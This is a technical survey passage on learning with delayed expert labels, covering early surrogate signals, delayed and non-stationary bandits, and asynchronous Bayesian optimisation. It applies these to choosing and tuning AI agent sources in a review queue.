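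*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about when to request scarce labels. Its image classifier continually adjusts itself to unlabelled images and requests a label when an unusually large share of its recent predictions are confident, on the theory that a correction helps most while the model is stable. With at most one label for every two batches of images, its average error on one benchmark was 57.2 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for a method that used a label in every batch. A learner that trains only on expert verdicts has no self-adjustment to keep stable, so a review team probably has a stronger case for requesting more labels after a change.

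The team can also make better use of the labels it already has. In experiments for *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that long delays greatly reduced accuracy. Several advanced methods that also learned from new, unlabelled data did no better than simple training on the late labels, but retraining on the stored examples most similar to the newest data recovered the accuracy of a learner without delay.

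### Labels that miss the deadline

Gaikwad asks how many examples a team needs if it has to train its classifier on a fixed date, before some of the labels are back. If q(W) is the share of labels that return within a window of length W, then n examples are worth roughly n · q(W). If 60 percent return in time, 2,000 runs are worth about 1,200.

The team may be able to pay experts to judge some runs immediately. Expediting B randomly chosen labels raises the effective number of labels to n · q(W) + B, up to a constant factor. The constant factor is needed because some of the expedited labels would have arrived in time anyway. Of 100 runs expedited at random, about 60 would have been labeled in time, so the team gains only about 40 labels.

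Gaikwad's priority rule avoids this by multiplying two numbers for each run. The first is how much the classifiers that fit the existing labels disagree about the run, measured as the share predicting a pass times the share predicting a failure. The second is the chance that the label will be late.

| Run | Classifiers predicting a pass | Disagreement | Chance of a late label | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
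| A | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 |
| B | 80% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.14 |

The classifiers are more divided over run A, but its label will probably arrive without any help, so the team should expedite run B. For a batch chosen in advance, picking runs in this way rules out at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) as many classifiers, on average, as the best possible batch would. In simulations, the rule did better at every budget than random choice or either number alone, even though it had to estimate the chance of lateness from data. The guarantee is about ruling out classifiers, and nobody has yet turned it into a bound on the error of the one that the team ends up using. (Paying for a verdict only after seeing an early signal is a separate problem.)

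The "Delay Complexity Dimension" of the paper's title reflects that silence can be informative, as when experts report passes much faster than failures. Gaikwad defines effective coverage as the fraction of the uncertainty about labels that the returned labels and the silences together remove. It equals q(W) if silence is unrelated to the outcome, and 1 if silence fully reveals the outcome. The dimension is the classifier family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its flexibility, divided by the effective coverage. Gaikwad proved that in the hardest cases, every learner needs a number of examples proportional to this dimension divided by the square of the allowed excess error.

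In a simulation that returned exactly half the labels in every condition, making silence more informative cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 1.87, close to the predicted 1.73. A theory based only on q(W) would predict no change.

The matching upper bound assumes an oracle that gives the learner the true probability that each silent run would pass. A real team can't check these probabilities because silent runs have no labels. It would need a model of how experts' delays depend on outcomes, and it is an open question under what conditions it could learn one. The upper and lower bounds also match only when passes and failures are about equally common, where effective coverage is at most 2.5 times q(W). Silence could be much more useful when failures are rare, but it is unknown whether a learner can fully exploit it then.

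Waiting for a later label can be better than using an immediate one if early labels are less reliable. In another simulation, labels were wrong less often the longer the learner waited, but a fixed deadline meant that longer waits left fewer examples. Excess error was 0.068 with immediate labels, almost zero with a moderate wait, and higher again with longer waits as examples ran out. A team whose reviewers revise many of their first-day verdicts may face the same trade-off.

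A theorem in Gaikwad's paper favours combining labellers who work at different speeds over using only the best one, but it assumes every labeller gets the same number of items, so a group of ten gets ten times as many labels as one labeller. The prediction failed in a simulation that fixed the total at 160 items. Sending all of them to the fastest labeller produced 138 usable labels, while dividing them among ten produced 84 and a worse classifier. The simulated labellers differed only in speed, so a mixed panel might still help if its members notice different kinds of errors.

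## Proofs about when early signals can replace waiting

Long before an expert reads a run in the review queue, its code has passed or failed a test suite, and another AI model can grade the result within minutes. If such a signal carried the same information as the expert's verdict, the ten-day wait would hardly matter. Few do, so theorists have worked out what conditions a weaker signal must meet before a learner can safely act on it.

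### From source to state to verdict

In *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023), the learner chooses an arm, immediately sees which of S states results, and finds out the loss d rounds later. In the review queue, the state could be a grade from 1 to 5 that a test suite gives each run as soon as it ends. The loss is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. The state arrives all at once, unlike the progressive feedback in the Spotify model.

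The chain assumes that the loss depends on the arm only through the state. Among runs with a grade of 4, experts must pass the same share whichever source the runs came from. A source's pass rate is then

Σ (share of the source's runs with grade s) × (pass rate of grade s),

where the sum covers the five grades. The team sees the shares without delay. It still needs experts to learn the pass rate of each grade, but these rates are the same for all sources, so a verdict on any run helps to evaluate all four.

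Medical statistics has a much older version of this condition. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines when a trial can use an early measurement in place of a late outcome such as death. The measurement is a valid surrogate if a test for no difference between treatments on the surrogate is also a valid test for no difference on the true outcome. Prentice gives two criteria for checking this. The rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment once the surrogate's history so far is known, and the surrogate must help to predict the outcome. The first criterion is the chain assumption with treatments in place of sources.

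An early signal can predict an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. Tumour response may predict survival, but Prentice pointed out that it can't stand in for survival if one treatment has life-threatening side effects, because tumour response doesn't capture the deaths they cause. Validity also depends on which treatments the trial compares. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in one of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a grade that works as a surrogate with the team's four sources may stop working when the team adds a fifth.

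One of Prentice's remedies was to use more categories, such as partial as well as complete tumour responses. Finer grades would also make the assumption more plausible in the review queue, but the bandit results show that regret grows with the number of states. According to Molenberghs and colleagues (2002), Prentice's criteria are hard to verify, and they are equivalent to the definition only for binary outcomes, such as pass-or-fail verdicts.

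### Which link has to stay stable

Each link in the chain from action to state to loss can have fixed probabilities or change arbitrarily. Esposito and colleagues proved that this difference affects the regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, only for the link from state to loss.

| Link from grade to verdict | Regret rate | Review queue with five grades (passes, constants omitted) |
|---|---|---|
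| Stable | √((K + min(S, d))T) | 134 |
| Can change arbitrarily | √((K + d)T) | 639 |

The second rate, a simpler form of the one that gave 830 earlier, is the same as for a learner with no early signals. To see why, suppose one source always gets grade 2 and the others always get grade 1. The team then learns nothing from the grade, because it already knows which source it chose. If experts keep changing their minds about what each grade is worth, the team still has to wait for verdicts. If the link between grades and verdicts is stable, suppliers can swap models as often as they like, because the team can see the change in the grades immediately.

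The figure of 134 leaves out the regret from learning what the grades mean. Esposito and colleagues proved that when sources can change arbitrarily, regret must also be at least of order (d + 1)√S in any project long enough for this to matter, which is about 449 passes in the queue. This start-up regret doesn't grow with T, but the long-run rate exceeds it only after about 22,000 runs, or more than four years at 20 a day. A team that knew the pass rate of each grade from an earlier project could avoid the start-up regret if the experts' standards hadn't changed.

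These rates allow for sources that change. If pass rates are fixed, the queue loses only about 15 passes to delay, and a new grading system can't prevent many of those losses because nobody knows which grades experts will pass until their verdicts come back.

### MetaBIO step by step

The algorithm behind the better rate, MetaBIO, is a wrapper around any bandit algorithm that can handle delayed losses. With a fixed delay of d rounds, it works like this:

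1. The inner algorithm names a source, and the team sees the grade of the resulting run.
2. If experts have already returned at least d verdicts on runs with that grade, MetaBIO immediately gives the inner algorithm the grade's estimated mean loss, as though it were the verdict on this run.
3. If there are fewer than d, MetaBIO waits for the real verdict, adds it to the grade's record, and then passes on the updated estimate.

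The estimate is the average loss for the grade minus a margin for chance. When delays vary, the threshold is the number of verdicts still pending instead of d.

The threshold limits how many runs have to wait. When a grade reaches d verdicts, at most d more runs with that grade can still be awaiting verdicts, so no more than about 2d runs per grade ever wait. The inner algorithm therefore faces a total delay of at most 2Sd², however long the project lasts. Using averages in place of verdicts adds error. An average of n verdicts is typically off by about 1/√n, and over the whole project these errors add up to about √(ST), or 100 passes in the queue.

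The review queue is too short to benefit from this guarantee. Its value of 2Sd² is 400,000, which equals the total delay D the team would face without any signals. If all five grades were equally common, each would reach 200 verdicts around day 60, and MetaBIO could then start substituting. A grade given to only one run in ten would never reach 200 verdicts.

Signals can also worsen performance when there are too many states to learn about. Esposito and colleagues handle this with MetaAdaBIO, which ignores the states until the accumulated delay exceeds a limit proportional to ST, up to logarithmic factors, and then switches to MetaBIO. With the constants in the proof, the queue would never reach that limit. In simulations with a much lower limit, MetaAdaBIO behaved as intended. With 14 states and a delay of 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than an algorithm that ignored the states, and MetaAdaBIO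 never switched to it. With 3 states and delays of 50 to 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same inner algorithm without signals.

### Paying for delay once instead of after every change

Early signals are most useful when sources change about as fast as verdicts arrive. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) study arms that change abruptly at unknown times while the link from signal to reward stays fixed. They compare the learner with the best arm at each moment, a stricter standard than the best single arm for the whole project.

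The algorithm uses only the most recent runs to estimate how often each source gets each grade, because older runs may come from a model that the supplier has replaced. It uses every verdict so far to estimate each grade's pass rate, because those rates don't change. It then picks the source with the highest plausible pass rate.

A learner that ignores signals has to wait for new verdicts after every change. Vernade and colleagues proved that with Γ changes, its regret includes a term of order (Γ + 1)d, capped at T. If sources in the review queue changed every ten working days, this term would be 2,000, the whole length of the project, because every verdict would describe a source that had since changed. With signals, the delay term is S(d + 1) regardless of the number of changes. For five grades that is about 1,005, so signals reduce the term only if there are more changes than grades. The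 algorithm also has to relearn how often each source gets each grade, and the regret from this still grows with the number of changes.

### Correcting machine-generated scores with real verdicts

A learner can also use a signal without trusting the chain, provided that real verdicts keep correcting it. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, let a machine-learning model score every run. The scores may be wrong by any amount, and by a different amount for each arm. Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, also needs a pool of scores for similar tasks that have no verdicts. It estimates each arm's mean reward as

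average verdict − λ × (average score on the judged runs − average score in the pool).

Suppose experts have passed 30 of 50 runs from one source. The model gave those 50 runs an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.65 across the pool, so the source probably got easier tasks than usual. If λ is 0.8, the estimated pass rate falls by 0.8 × 0.05, from 0.60 to 0.56. If the model scored every run 0.2 too high, both averages would rise equally and the estimate would stay the same. The algorithm estimates λ from how closely scores have matched verdicts, so a score that doesn't help predict the verdict has almost no effect.

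With a large enough pool, this multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between scores and verdicts. When gaps are small, the main term of the regret bound shrinks by nearly the same factor. The sharpest version of the theorem assumes that scores and rewards are jointly normal.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on choosing among three commercial language models to answer exam questions. The surrogate was whether a freely available model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered the same questions correctly. This score reflects only how hard the questions were. It is the same whichever commercial model the learner picks, so it can't show which one is best. Even so, with ρ² at about 0.146, regret fell roughly in proportion, as if the learner had 117 verdicts for every 100 it received. In the review queue, a score of this quality would make each verdict more informative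 but wouldn't make any arrive sooner. MLA-UCB needs real rewards from every arm before it can start, and in the bandit model these are assumed to arrive without delay.

### Paying for a verdict after seeing the signal

When experts can judge only some of the runs, an early signal can help choose which ones. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) studies a learner that sees the signal first and then decides whether to request the true outcome. The paper's algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit, chooses among N policies, which are rules for assigning tasks to arms, and requests exactly B true outcomes over T rounds. Regret depends only on the true outcomes.

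For each run, the algorithm predicts the verdict from the signal and sets a probability P of buying the real one. If the prediction is h and the verdict is Y, it records

- h + (Y − h)/P if it buys the verdict, which happens with probability P;
- h if it doesn't, which happens with probability 1 − P.

The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

P · h + (Y − h) + (1 − P) · h = Y.

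The predictions cancel, so even a very inaccurate prediction leaves the estimate right on average. For example, suppose the algorithm predicts 0.8 for a run that an expert would fail, and requests the verdict with probability 1/4. It records −2.4 a quarter of the time and 0.8 otherwise, which averages to 0, the value of a failing verdict. Poor predictions make the records noisier, because the correction is larger when the verdict is far from the prediction.

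The proof requires P to be above zero for every run that could affect the choice between policies. Among runs with the same signal, the decision to buy must also be unrelated to the verdict. A team would break this second condition by letting reviewers pick runs that looked good to them for reasons the signal didn't capture.

The algorithm first sets P by how much the verdict could help it choose between policies. If every plausible policy would give a task to the same source, the verdict can't help. After seeing the signal, the algorithm shifts its requests towards runs whose verdicts are still uncertain. For example, a run that crashed in its first minute will almost surely fail, so its verdict is rarely worth requesting.

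Up to logarithmic factors, regret relative to the best policy is at most

√(KT log N) · (1 + √(T/B)).

If experts could judge 200 of the queue's 2,000 runs, the factor in brackets would be about 4.2, compared with 2 if they judged every run. Lee and Kosorok also proved that no learner can avoid the √(T/B) growth in the worst case, even with an early signal. In some problems, though, seeing the signal before deciding whether to request an expert judgment greatly changes the regret.

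The paper's example has two actions, which could be two sources that differ only on runs that reach one difficult step. A share q of runs reach that step, whichever source the team uses. On those runs, the better source always earns 1 and the worse source always earns 0. Every other run earns 1/2. The log records whether a run reached the step but not whether the agent got it right, so the signal doesn't help the team tell which source is better.

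A learner that sees the log first can wait for a run that reaches the step and request the verdict on that run, which settles the question. Until then it guesses, which loses q/2 per run on average. The wait lasts about 1/q runs, so the expected loss is at most half a pass, however long the project is. A learner that has to decide before seeing the log will waste most of its requests on runs that earn 1/2 from either source. If q is 1/(2B), it has at least an even chance of never getting an informative verdict, and its worst-case regret is at least T/(8B). With B = 20 requests and T = 2,000 runs, this lower bound is 12.5 passes.

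In this model, the learner sees an outcome in the same round it buys it. With a ten-day wait, the team would guess for another 200 runs after buying the informative verdict, adding 2.5 passes in this example. Lee and Kosorok's regret bounds don't cover such waits.

They also tested the full algorithm in simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 purchases. It had lower regret than versions based only on how much a verdict could matter or only on how uncertain it was.

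### When tidy steps mean different things

The chain assumption is doubtful in expert review. An agent's run is likely to get a higher early grade for visible qualities such as a clear plan and tidy intermediate steps. Suppose source B's supplier has trained its agent to work tidily, while source A, the best source, has had no such training.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that look tidy | 50% | 80% |
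| Pass rate of tidy runs | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Pass rate of untidy runs | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True pass rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate estimated through the signal | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Tidy runs pass more often than untidy ones for both sources, so tidiness does predict the verdict. But a method that relies on the chain pools the verdicts from both sources. With 100 runs from each, the pooled pass rates are 55 percent for tidy runs and 27 percent for untidy ones. The method then gives B the higher estimate because B is tidy more often. More verdicts don't correct the mistake, because the pooled rates approach B's own as the team sends more of its work to B. A's estimate falls to 0.33 while B's settles at 0.40. For the rest of the project, the team gets on average one fewer pass in every ten runs.

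Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022) proved in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits* that an algorithm that relies on the chain assumption can have regret proportional to T when the assumption is false. Their own algorithm estimates each arm's mean twice, once from the arm's own rewards and once through the signal. If the two estimates differ by too much, it permanently switches to ordinary UCB. For source A, the two estimates would be 0.50 and 0.41.

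A team could also compare the pass rates of tidy runs from different sources. Here they differ by 0.25, and 100 verdicts on each source would usually be enough to detect that difference, but not the 0.1 gap in overall pass rates. The team would have to repeat this check whenever a supplier changed its agent, and wait ten days for the verdicts each time.

Small violations of the assumption that the arm affects the reward only through the signal may be harmless. In a simulation with two arms and no delay, Vernade and colleagues made the signal random in some rounds and let the reward in those rounds depend directly on the arm. When this happened in 10 percent of rounds, their algorithm did at least as well as UCB. At 30 percent, in a case where the direct effect changed which arm was better, their algorithm kept losing reward while UCB found the better arm.

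The chain is more attractive when there are many arms, because it can then reduce regret even when feedback isn't delayed. With 40 sources and five grades, the rate falls from √(KT), about 283 passes, to √(ST), or 100, if the learner already has good estimates of how often each source gets each grade. Shahverdikondori, Rezaeimoghadam and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for best-arm identification in *Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback*. In that setting, the learner may even benefit from picking a worse arm that often produces a state it needs to learn more about.

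Protecting against a false assumption reduces this gain. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, proved that an algorithm's worst-case regret when the chain holds, multiplied by its worst-case regret in general, must be at least of order KT, unless the general regret is proportional to T. In the example, an algorithm with a worst-case regret of 100 when the chain holds could therefore have a regret of about 800 when it doesn't, compared with 283 for one that doesn't use the grades. With only four sources and five grades, the chain offers no such gain, so the team would take the risk only to reduce the effect of delay.

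Data on AI judges suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three AI judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third. A source whose runs tend to be long could therefore look much worse than it is, although these figures don't prove that length caused the errors.

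Evaluators often measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's scores. Suppose a judge recognises 80 percent of both passes and failures on average, but only 60 percent of the best agent's passes because its runs are long. The judge would pass 40 percent of that agent's runs, and the usual correction would estimate its pass rate at 0.33, below its rivals' 0.40. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that such a correction was off by up to 0.245 and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts.

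Having experts review a random sample of runs and using the same correction term as the Audited Surrogate Bandit kept the largest bias below 0.003. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that a similar method stayed valid even when the LLM judges shared most of their errors, because judge quality affects only how many expert labels the method needs. By contrast, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that if experts review mainly the doubtful cases, a simple average of their verdicts can stay biased however many cases they review.

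## Simulations of search with evaluations still pending

So far the team has chosen among a handful of fixed sources. It may also want to tune them, for example by choosing how many hours a run may last or how many attempts an agent gets at each step. The possible settings then far outnumber the tests the team can run, and each result takes ten working days. Engineers who tune neural networks or design batteries have the same problem, and much of what they know about searching while results are pending comes from simulations.

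### Choosing the next test

Their usual method, Bayesian optimization, has two parts. The first is a model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the result of a test at any setting. A Gaussian process gives both a mean, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so a test of a four-hour limit also reduces the uncertainty at four and a half hours. A number called the lengthscale controls how far this influence extends, and the software normally estimates it from the results so far.

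The second part is an acquisition rule, which scores each setting and picks the one with the highest score. The UCB rule's score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Expected improvement scores a setting by the expected amount by which it will beat the best result so far, counting a shortfall as zero.

Suppose the team is choosing between limits of four and eight hours. A test consists of 25 runs, and its result is the share of runs that experts pass. Chance alone gives this share a standard deviation of about 0.10. The model predicts a pass rate of 0.50 for four hours and 0.45 for eight, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The two limits are far enough apart that a result for one doesn't change the prediction for the other. With a multiplier of 2, UCB gives them scores of 0.70 and 0.65, so the team tests the four-hour limit.

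At 20 runs a day, the team starts its next test a little over a day later. No verdicts have arrived, so the model and the scores haven't changed, and the rule picks four hours again. It would do so about eight times before the first result came back. With a continuous range of limits, it would also propose the same point each time.

### What to do about a pending result

When the result for four hours arrives, the new mean will be halfway between 0.50 and the result, and the standard deviation will fall to about 0.07. The second change is the same whatever the result, because a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends only on where the tests are. Most remedies use this fact to lower the score of a pending setting:

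- The **kriging believer** fills in the predicted mean as though it were the result (kriging is an older name for prediction with Gaussian processes). The mean stays where it is and the uncertainty shrinks.
- The **constant liar** fills in the same fixed number for every pending test.
- **Fantasies** are possible results drawn at random from the model's prediction. The team recalculates the scores for each one and averages them.
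- **GP-BUCB** leaves the mean alone and shrinks the uncertainty, which has the same effect on the model as the kriging believer. Its guarantee also requires a larger multiplier, to allow for the missing results.
- **Local penalization** multiplies each score by a factor that is 0 at a pending setting and rises to 1 some distance away. The distance depends on an estimate of how steeply results can change.
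- **Thompson sampling** draws one random function from the model and picks its highest point. It ignores pending tests and relies on chance to vary the choices.

| Treatment of the pending test | Score for four hours | Score for eight hours | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.70 | 0.65 | Four hours |
| Kriging believer, filling in 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Eight hours |
| Constant liar, filling in 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.65 | Eight hours |
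| Constant liar, filling in 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | Four hours |
| Fantasies, averaged | 0.64 | 0.65 | Eight hours |
| GP-BUCB with a multiplier of 3 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Eight hours |
| Local penalization | 0 | 0.65 | Eight hours |
| Thompson sampling | Random | Random | Four hours, with probability 0.64 |

The kriging believer and the averaged fantasies give the same score here. Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) proved in *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization* that they always do for UCB, because the score changes in proportion to the result, so high and low fantasized results cancel in the average. With expected improvement, the two scores can differ.

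In *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026) argue that the ordinary kriging believer is overconfident because it treats a guess as a fact. They instead fill in a single random fantasy for each decision. In the example, 45 percent of the time this would lead to a second test of four hours.

*New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (Rubin, 2018) adds fantasies to Thompson sampling to make pending settings less likely choices. But if the team draws a fantasy from the model and then draws a function that takes it into account, that function has the same distribution overall as one drawn without the fantasy, so the chance of repeating four hours stays at 64 percent. Sugiura and colleagues note that their method, when combined with Thompson sampling, also reduces to ordinary parallel Thompson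 sampling.

### Many tests at once or one after another

Researchers in Bayesian optimization often measure simple regret, the difference between the best possible result and the best one found so far. Unlike the regret in earlier sections, it doesn't count the poor settings a team tries along the way.

Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, studied M workers, such as computers, each running one test at a time. For n completed tests, they proved that the expected simple regret of Thompson sampling is at most about

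√(ξ log(n) Ψ / n),

where Ψ is the most that n tests can reveal about the function. The factor ξ allows for what the pending tests could reveal, and equals 1 when the tests run in sequence. It stays below a constant if the workers first test the settings where the model is most uncertain. The team can plan these opening tests in advance, because their results don't affect where the model is uncertain. Up to a constant, n tests spread over many workers are then as good as n in sequence.

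Running tests in parallel gets more of them through the review queue. A team that waited for each result before starting the next test would complete 8 tests in 100 days, while one that kept submitting tests while results were pending would complete 72.

The constant could still be large. Without the opening phase, √ξ would be at least 11 if seven other tests were pending and each was as uncertain as those in the example. In simulations on a standard test function called Park1, sequential Thompson sampling did better than the parallel versions for the same number of tests, as the theorem suggests. Kandasamy and colleagues started their simulations with random tests because the opening phase in the proof requires knowing the lengthscale before collecting any data.

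### Whether to wait for slow workers

A synchronous method waits for every worker to finish before it assigns the next batch, while an asynchronous method gives each worker a new test as soon as that worker is free. The synchronous method chooses tests with more information but leaves some workers idle.

Kandasamy and colleagues proved that, under a time limit, asynchronous Thompson sampling has a better regret bound than the synchronous version because it completes more tests. The advantage depends on how much test times vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, the slowest of eight workers takes 2.7 days on average, so the asynchronous method completes 2.7 times as many tests. If times are spread evenly between zero and two days, the ratio is about 1.8. If every test takes the same time, workers that start together also finish together, so waiting for them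 all adds no delay.

In simulations on standard test functions, with evaluation times drawn from four distributions, asynchronous Thompson sampling did best on every function but one. On that one, all the asynchronous methods did about equally well and beat the synchronous ones. Filling in results for pending evaluations did not improve Thompson sampling and sometimes made it slightly worse.

Kandasamy and colleagues also tuned the size of each layer in a six-layer image classifier. Each method had four graphics processors for two hours, and training a candidate took between 4 and 16 minutes. The asynchronous methods completed 80 to 105 tests and the synchronous ones 56 to 68. After full training, the best classifiers that each method had found reached these average accuracies over nine repetitions:

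| Method | Waits for all workers | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | No | about 80% |
| Expected improvement, ignoring pending tests | No | about 80% |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | 77.2% |
| Random choice | No | 76.1% |
| GP-BUCB | Yes | 74.4% |

Random choice outperformed a synchronous method with a theoretical guarantee by two points, but nine repetitions are too few to give much confidence in that difference. The experiment violated the proof's assumption that test times are unrelated to the settings, because larger classifiers took longer to train. The asynchronous methods kept their advantage despite this.

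### Whether pending tests need special treatment

In *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation*, De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2020) ran a larger comparison, with 15 test functions, 4, 8 or 16 workers, and 51 repetitions of about 200 tests each. Each time their method, AEGiS, chooses a setting, it either takes the one with the best predicted mean, uses Thompson sampling, or picks at random among those that offer the best trade-offs between a good prediction and high uncertainty. AEGiS was best, or statistically tied for best, on 10 of the 15 functions.

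Thompson sampling was sometimes worse than random search. It explores too little when there are few settings to tune, because the functions it samples soon become nearly identical, and too much when there are many, because the model remains uncertain almost everywhere. AEGiS therefore relies more on the predicted mean as the number of settings grows. With ten settings, it chooses the point with the best predicted value 37 percent of the time, and these choices still explore somewhat by accident because the model has errors. A regret bound that assumes a correct model does not account for this accidental exploration.

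The kriging believer and local penalization performed worse relative to the other methods as the number of workers grew. De Ath and colleagues suspect that errors in the size of the penalties add up when many tests are pending. But these two methods were the best at tuning a simulated robot with four controls, so the ranking depends on the problem.

Riegler and colleagues tested ordinary UCB and expected improvement with pending tests ignored, which De Ath and colleagues did not. They found that no method designed for pending tests beat both rules on the synthetic functions. The ordinary rules also did well at tuning two machine-learning models and at recovering a simulated planet's starting conditions with 20 workers.

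They explain this by arguing that the premise of the special methods is usually false. An asynchronous worker becomes free only when its test finishes, and the result updates the model before the next test is chosen. Early in a search, a new result can change the estimated lengthscale and so shift predictions everywhere. Later, it mainly changes predictions nearby, which is enough because the search should by then be concentrating on a small region. Riegler and colleagues measured how far each new test was from those still pending. The ordinary rules rarely chose a point close to a pending one, and their distances closely matched those of a sequential search with every result available. Penalization kept tests further apart and seemed to explore too much.

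They also proved a regret bound for asynchronous UCB of the same order as the one for Thompson sampling. The bounds therefore can't explain why UCB did so much better on functions with many inputs. The proof also requires the UCB multiplier to grow slowly during the search, but the simulations used a fixed multiplier, which worked well.

These findings partly conflict with those of Kandasamy and colleagues, whose simulations favoured Thompson sampling over ordinary expected improvement. Riegler and colleagues attribute the difference to a newer version of expected improvement that avoids numerical problems. In the older image-classifier experiment, the two methods already performed about equally.

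Sugiura and colleagues judged the kriging believer more favourably, but in a different setting. Their main experiments used synchronous batches, where the method has to choose several tests without new results in between. An ordinary rule would choose the same point for the whole batch. Over 100 repetitions per condition, the kriging believer, its randomized version and local penalization did about equally well in nearly every case. GP-BUCB and parallel Thompson sampling, which both have regret guarantees, often did worse, probably because they explored too much. The randomized version also has a guarantee, and its bound on simple regret doesn't grow with the number of workers.

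Existing software uses both approaches. *mlr3mbo* (2026), an R package, lets each worker run its own sequential search and share results through a database. *AP-BMM* (2025), a method for merging language models, keeps a list of pending tests and scores each candidate by what it would add to those tests.

For the review queue, the team must choose its first eight tests without any results, so it should spread them over the range of time limits. After that, it receives the verdicts from one test for each new test it starts, and an ordinary rule for choosing tests may be good enough.

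### When delays are random

Riegler and colleagues' argument depends on a result arriving before each new choice. In *Bayesian Optimization under Stochastic Delayed Feedback*, Verma, Dai and Low (2022) study a learner that starts a test in every round, even if earlier results are still pending. Until a result arrives, their method fills in the lowest value the function can take, such as zero for a pass rate. This is a severe version of the constant liar, and it pushes the search away from every pending point. In the two-limit example, it would cut the score for four hours from 0.70 to 0.39.

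Verma and colleagues count each pending result as zero, the opposite of Han's rule for censored verdicts, which counts pending runs as passes in case a good source's passes are slow or missing. They assume that delay is independent of the outcome, and they aim to avoid testing the same place twice. They widen the model's confidence intervals to allow for the false zeros, and replace each zero if the real result arrives within m rounds. If only some results arrive in time, the regret bound grows in inverse proportion to that share.

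In simulations with delays averaging ten rounds, a cutoff m of 20 rounds worked about as well as one of 40, while a much shorter cutoff discarded too many results and increased regret. When tuning three machine-learning models, the method beat ordinary UCB, GP-BUCB and Thompson sampling that ignored pending tests.

The conflict with Riegler and colleagues may come partly from rounds in which no result arrives, when ordinary UCB repeats its previous choice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Verma and colleagues' method also won when every delay was exactly ten rounds and a result therefore arrived in every round after the start. Their problems had one to three settings to tune, while the synthetic functions in Riegler and colleagues' main comparison had at least five. Repeated choices may be more likely with fewer settings. No simulation has yet compared filling in the lowest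 value with the newer version of expected improvement, so it is unclear which would do better in a review queue with one or two settings.

### Cheap tests alongside full ones

A team can also use the wait to run quicker, less accurate tests. In *Combining Multi-Fidelity Modelling and Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimization*, Folch, Lee and colleagues (2022) wanted to design materials for pouch-cell batteries intended for electric cars. Small coin cells are cheaper and quicker to make and give a rough idea of how a material will perform. Some tests take weeks and others months, so the next experiment has to start while earlier ones are still running.

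A simple model keeps a separate Gaussian process for each kind of test and assumes a known maximum gap between the approximate result and the true one. Suppose the pass rate from AI grades is always within 0.10 of the experts' pass rate. If the AI pass rate for a time limit is at most 0.40, the experts' rate is at most 0.50. The team uses this upper bound when it is lower than the one from expert verdicts, which lets it rule out poor settings without waiting for an expert. A more flexible model learns from the data how the two kinds of test are related, but it takes more computation and is harder to set up by hand.

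Searches of this kind start with cheap tests and gradually move to full ones. In simulations, running both kinds of test in parallel could beat both a parallel search that used only full tests and a search that used both kinds but ran one test at a time. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to online services, combining experiments that last a few hours or days with long-running ones. The long-running experiments remain necessary because the short ones may be biased.

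Another option is to settle for a good setting instead of searching for the best. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization Using Satisficing Thompson Sampling for Time-Sensitive Black-Box Optimization* (Song and Jiang, 2023) considers fast charging for lithium-ion batteries, where a full test of battery life can take months or years. Its method looks for a setting that is nearly as good as the best one but takes less information to identify. The team sets a single number to choose how much performance to give up. In a simulation of battery charging, the method beat parallel Thompson sampling, both with and without waiting for all workers to finish. The simulation covers only one design problem, but the reasoning applies wherever the team can run far fewer tests than there are settings.

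*Work While They Sleep* (2026) uses the time while tests are running to average over many plausible lengthscales. This takes longer to compute than fitting one lengthscale to the results and treating it as correct, as most software does, but it accounts for more of the model's uncertainty.

### Smooth functions and human verdicts

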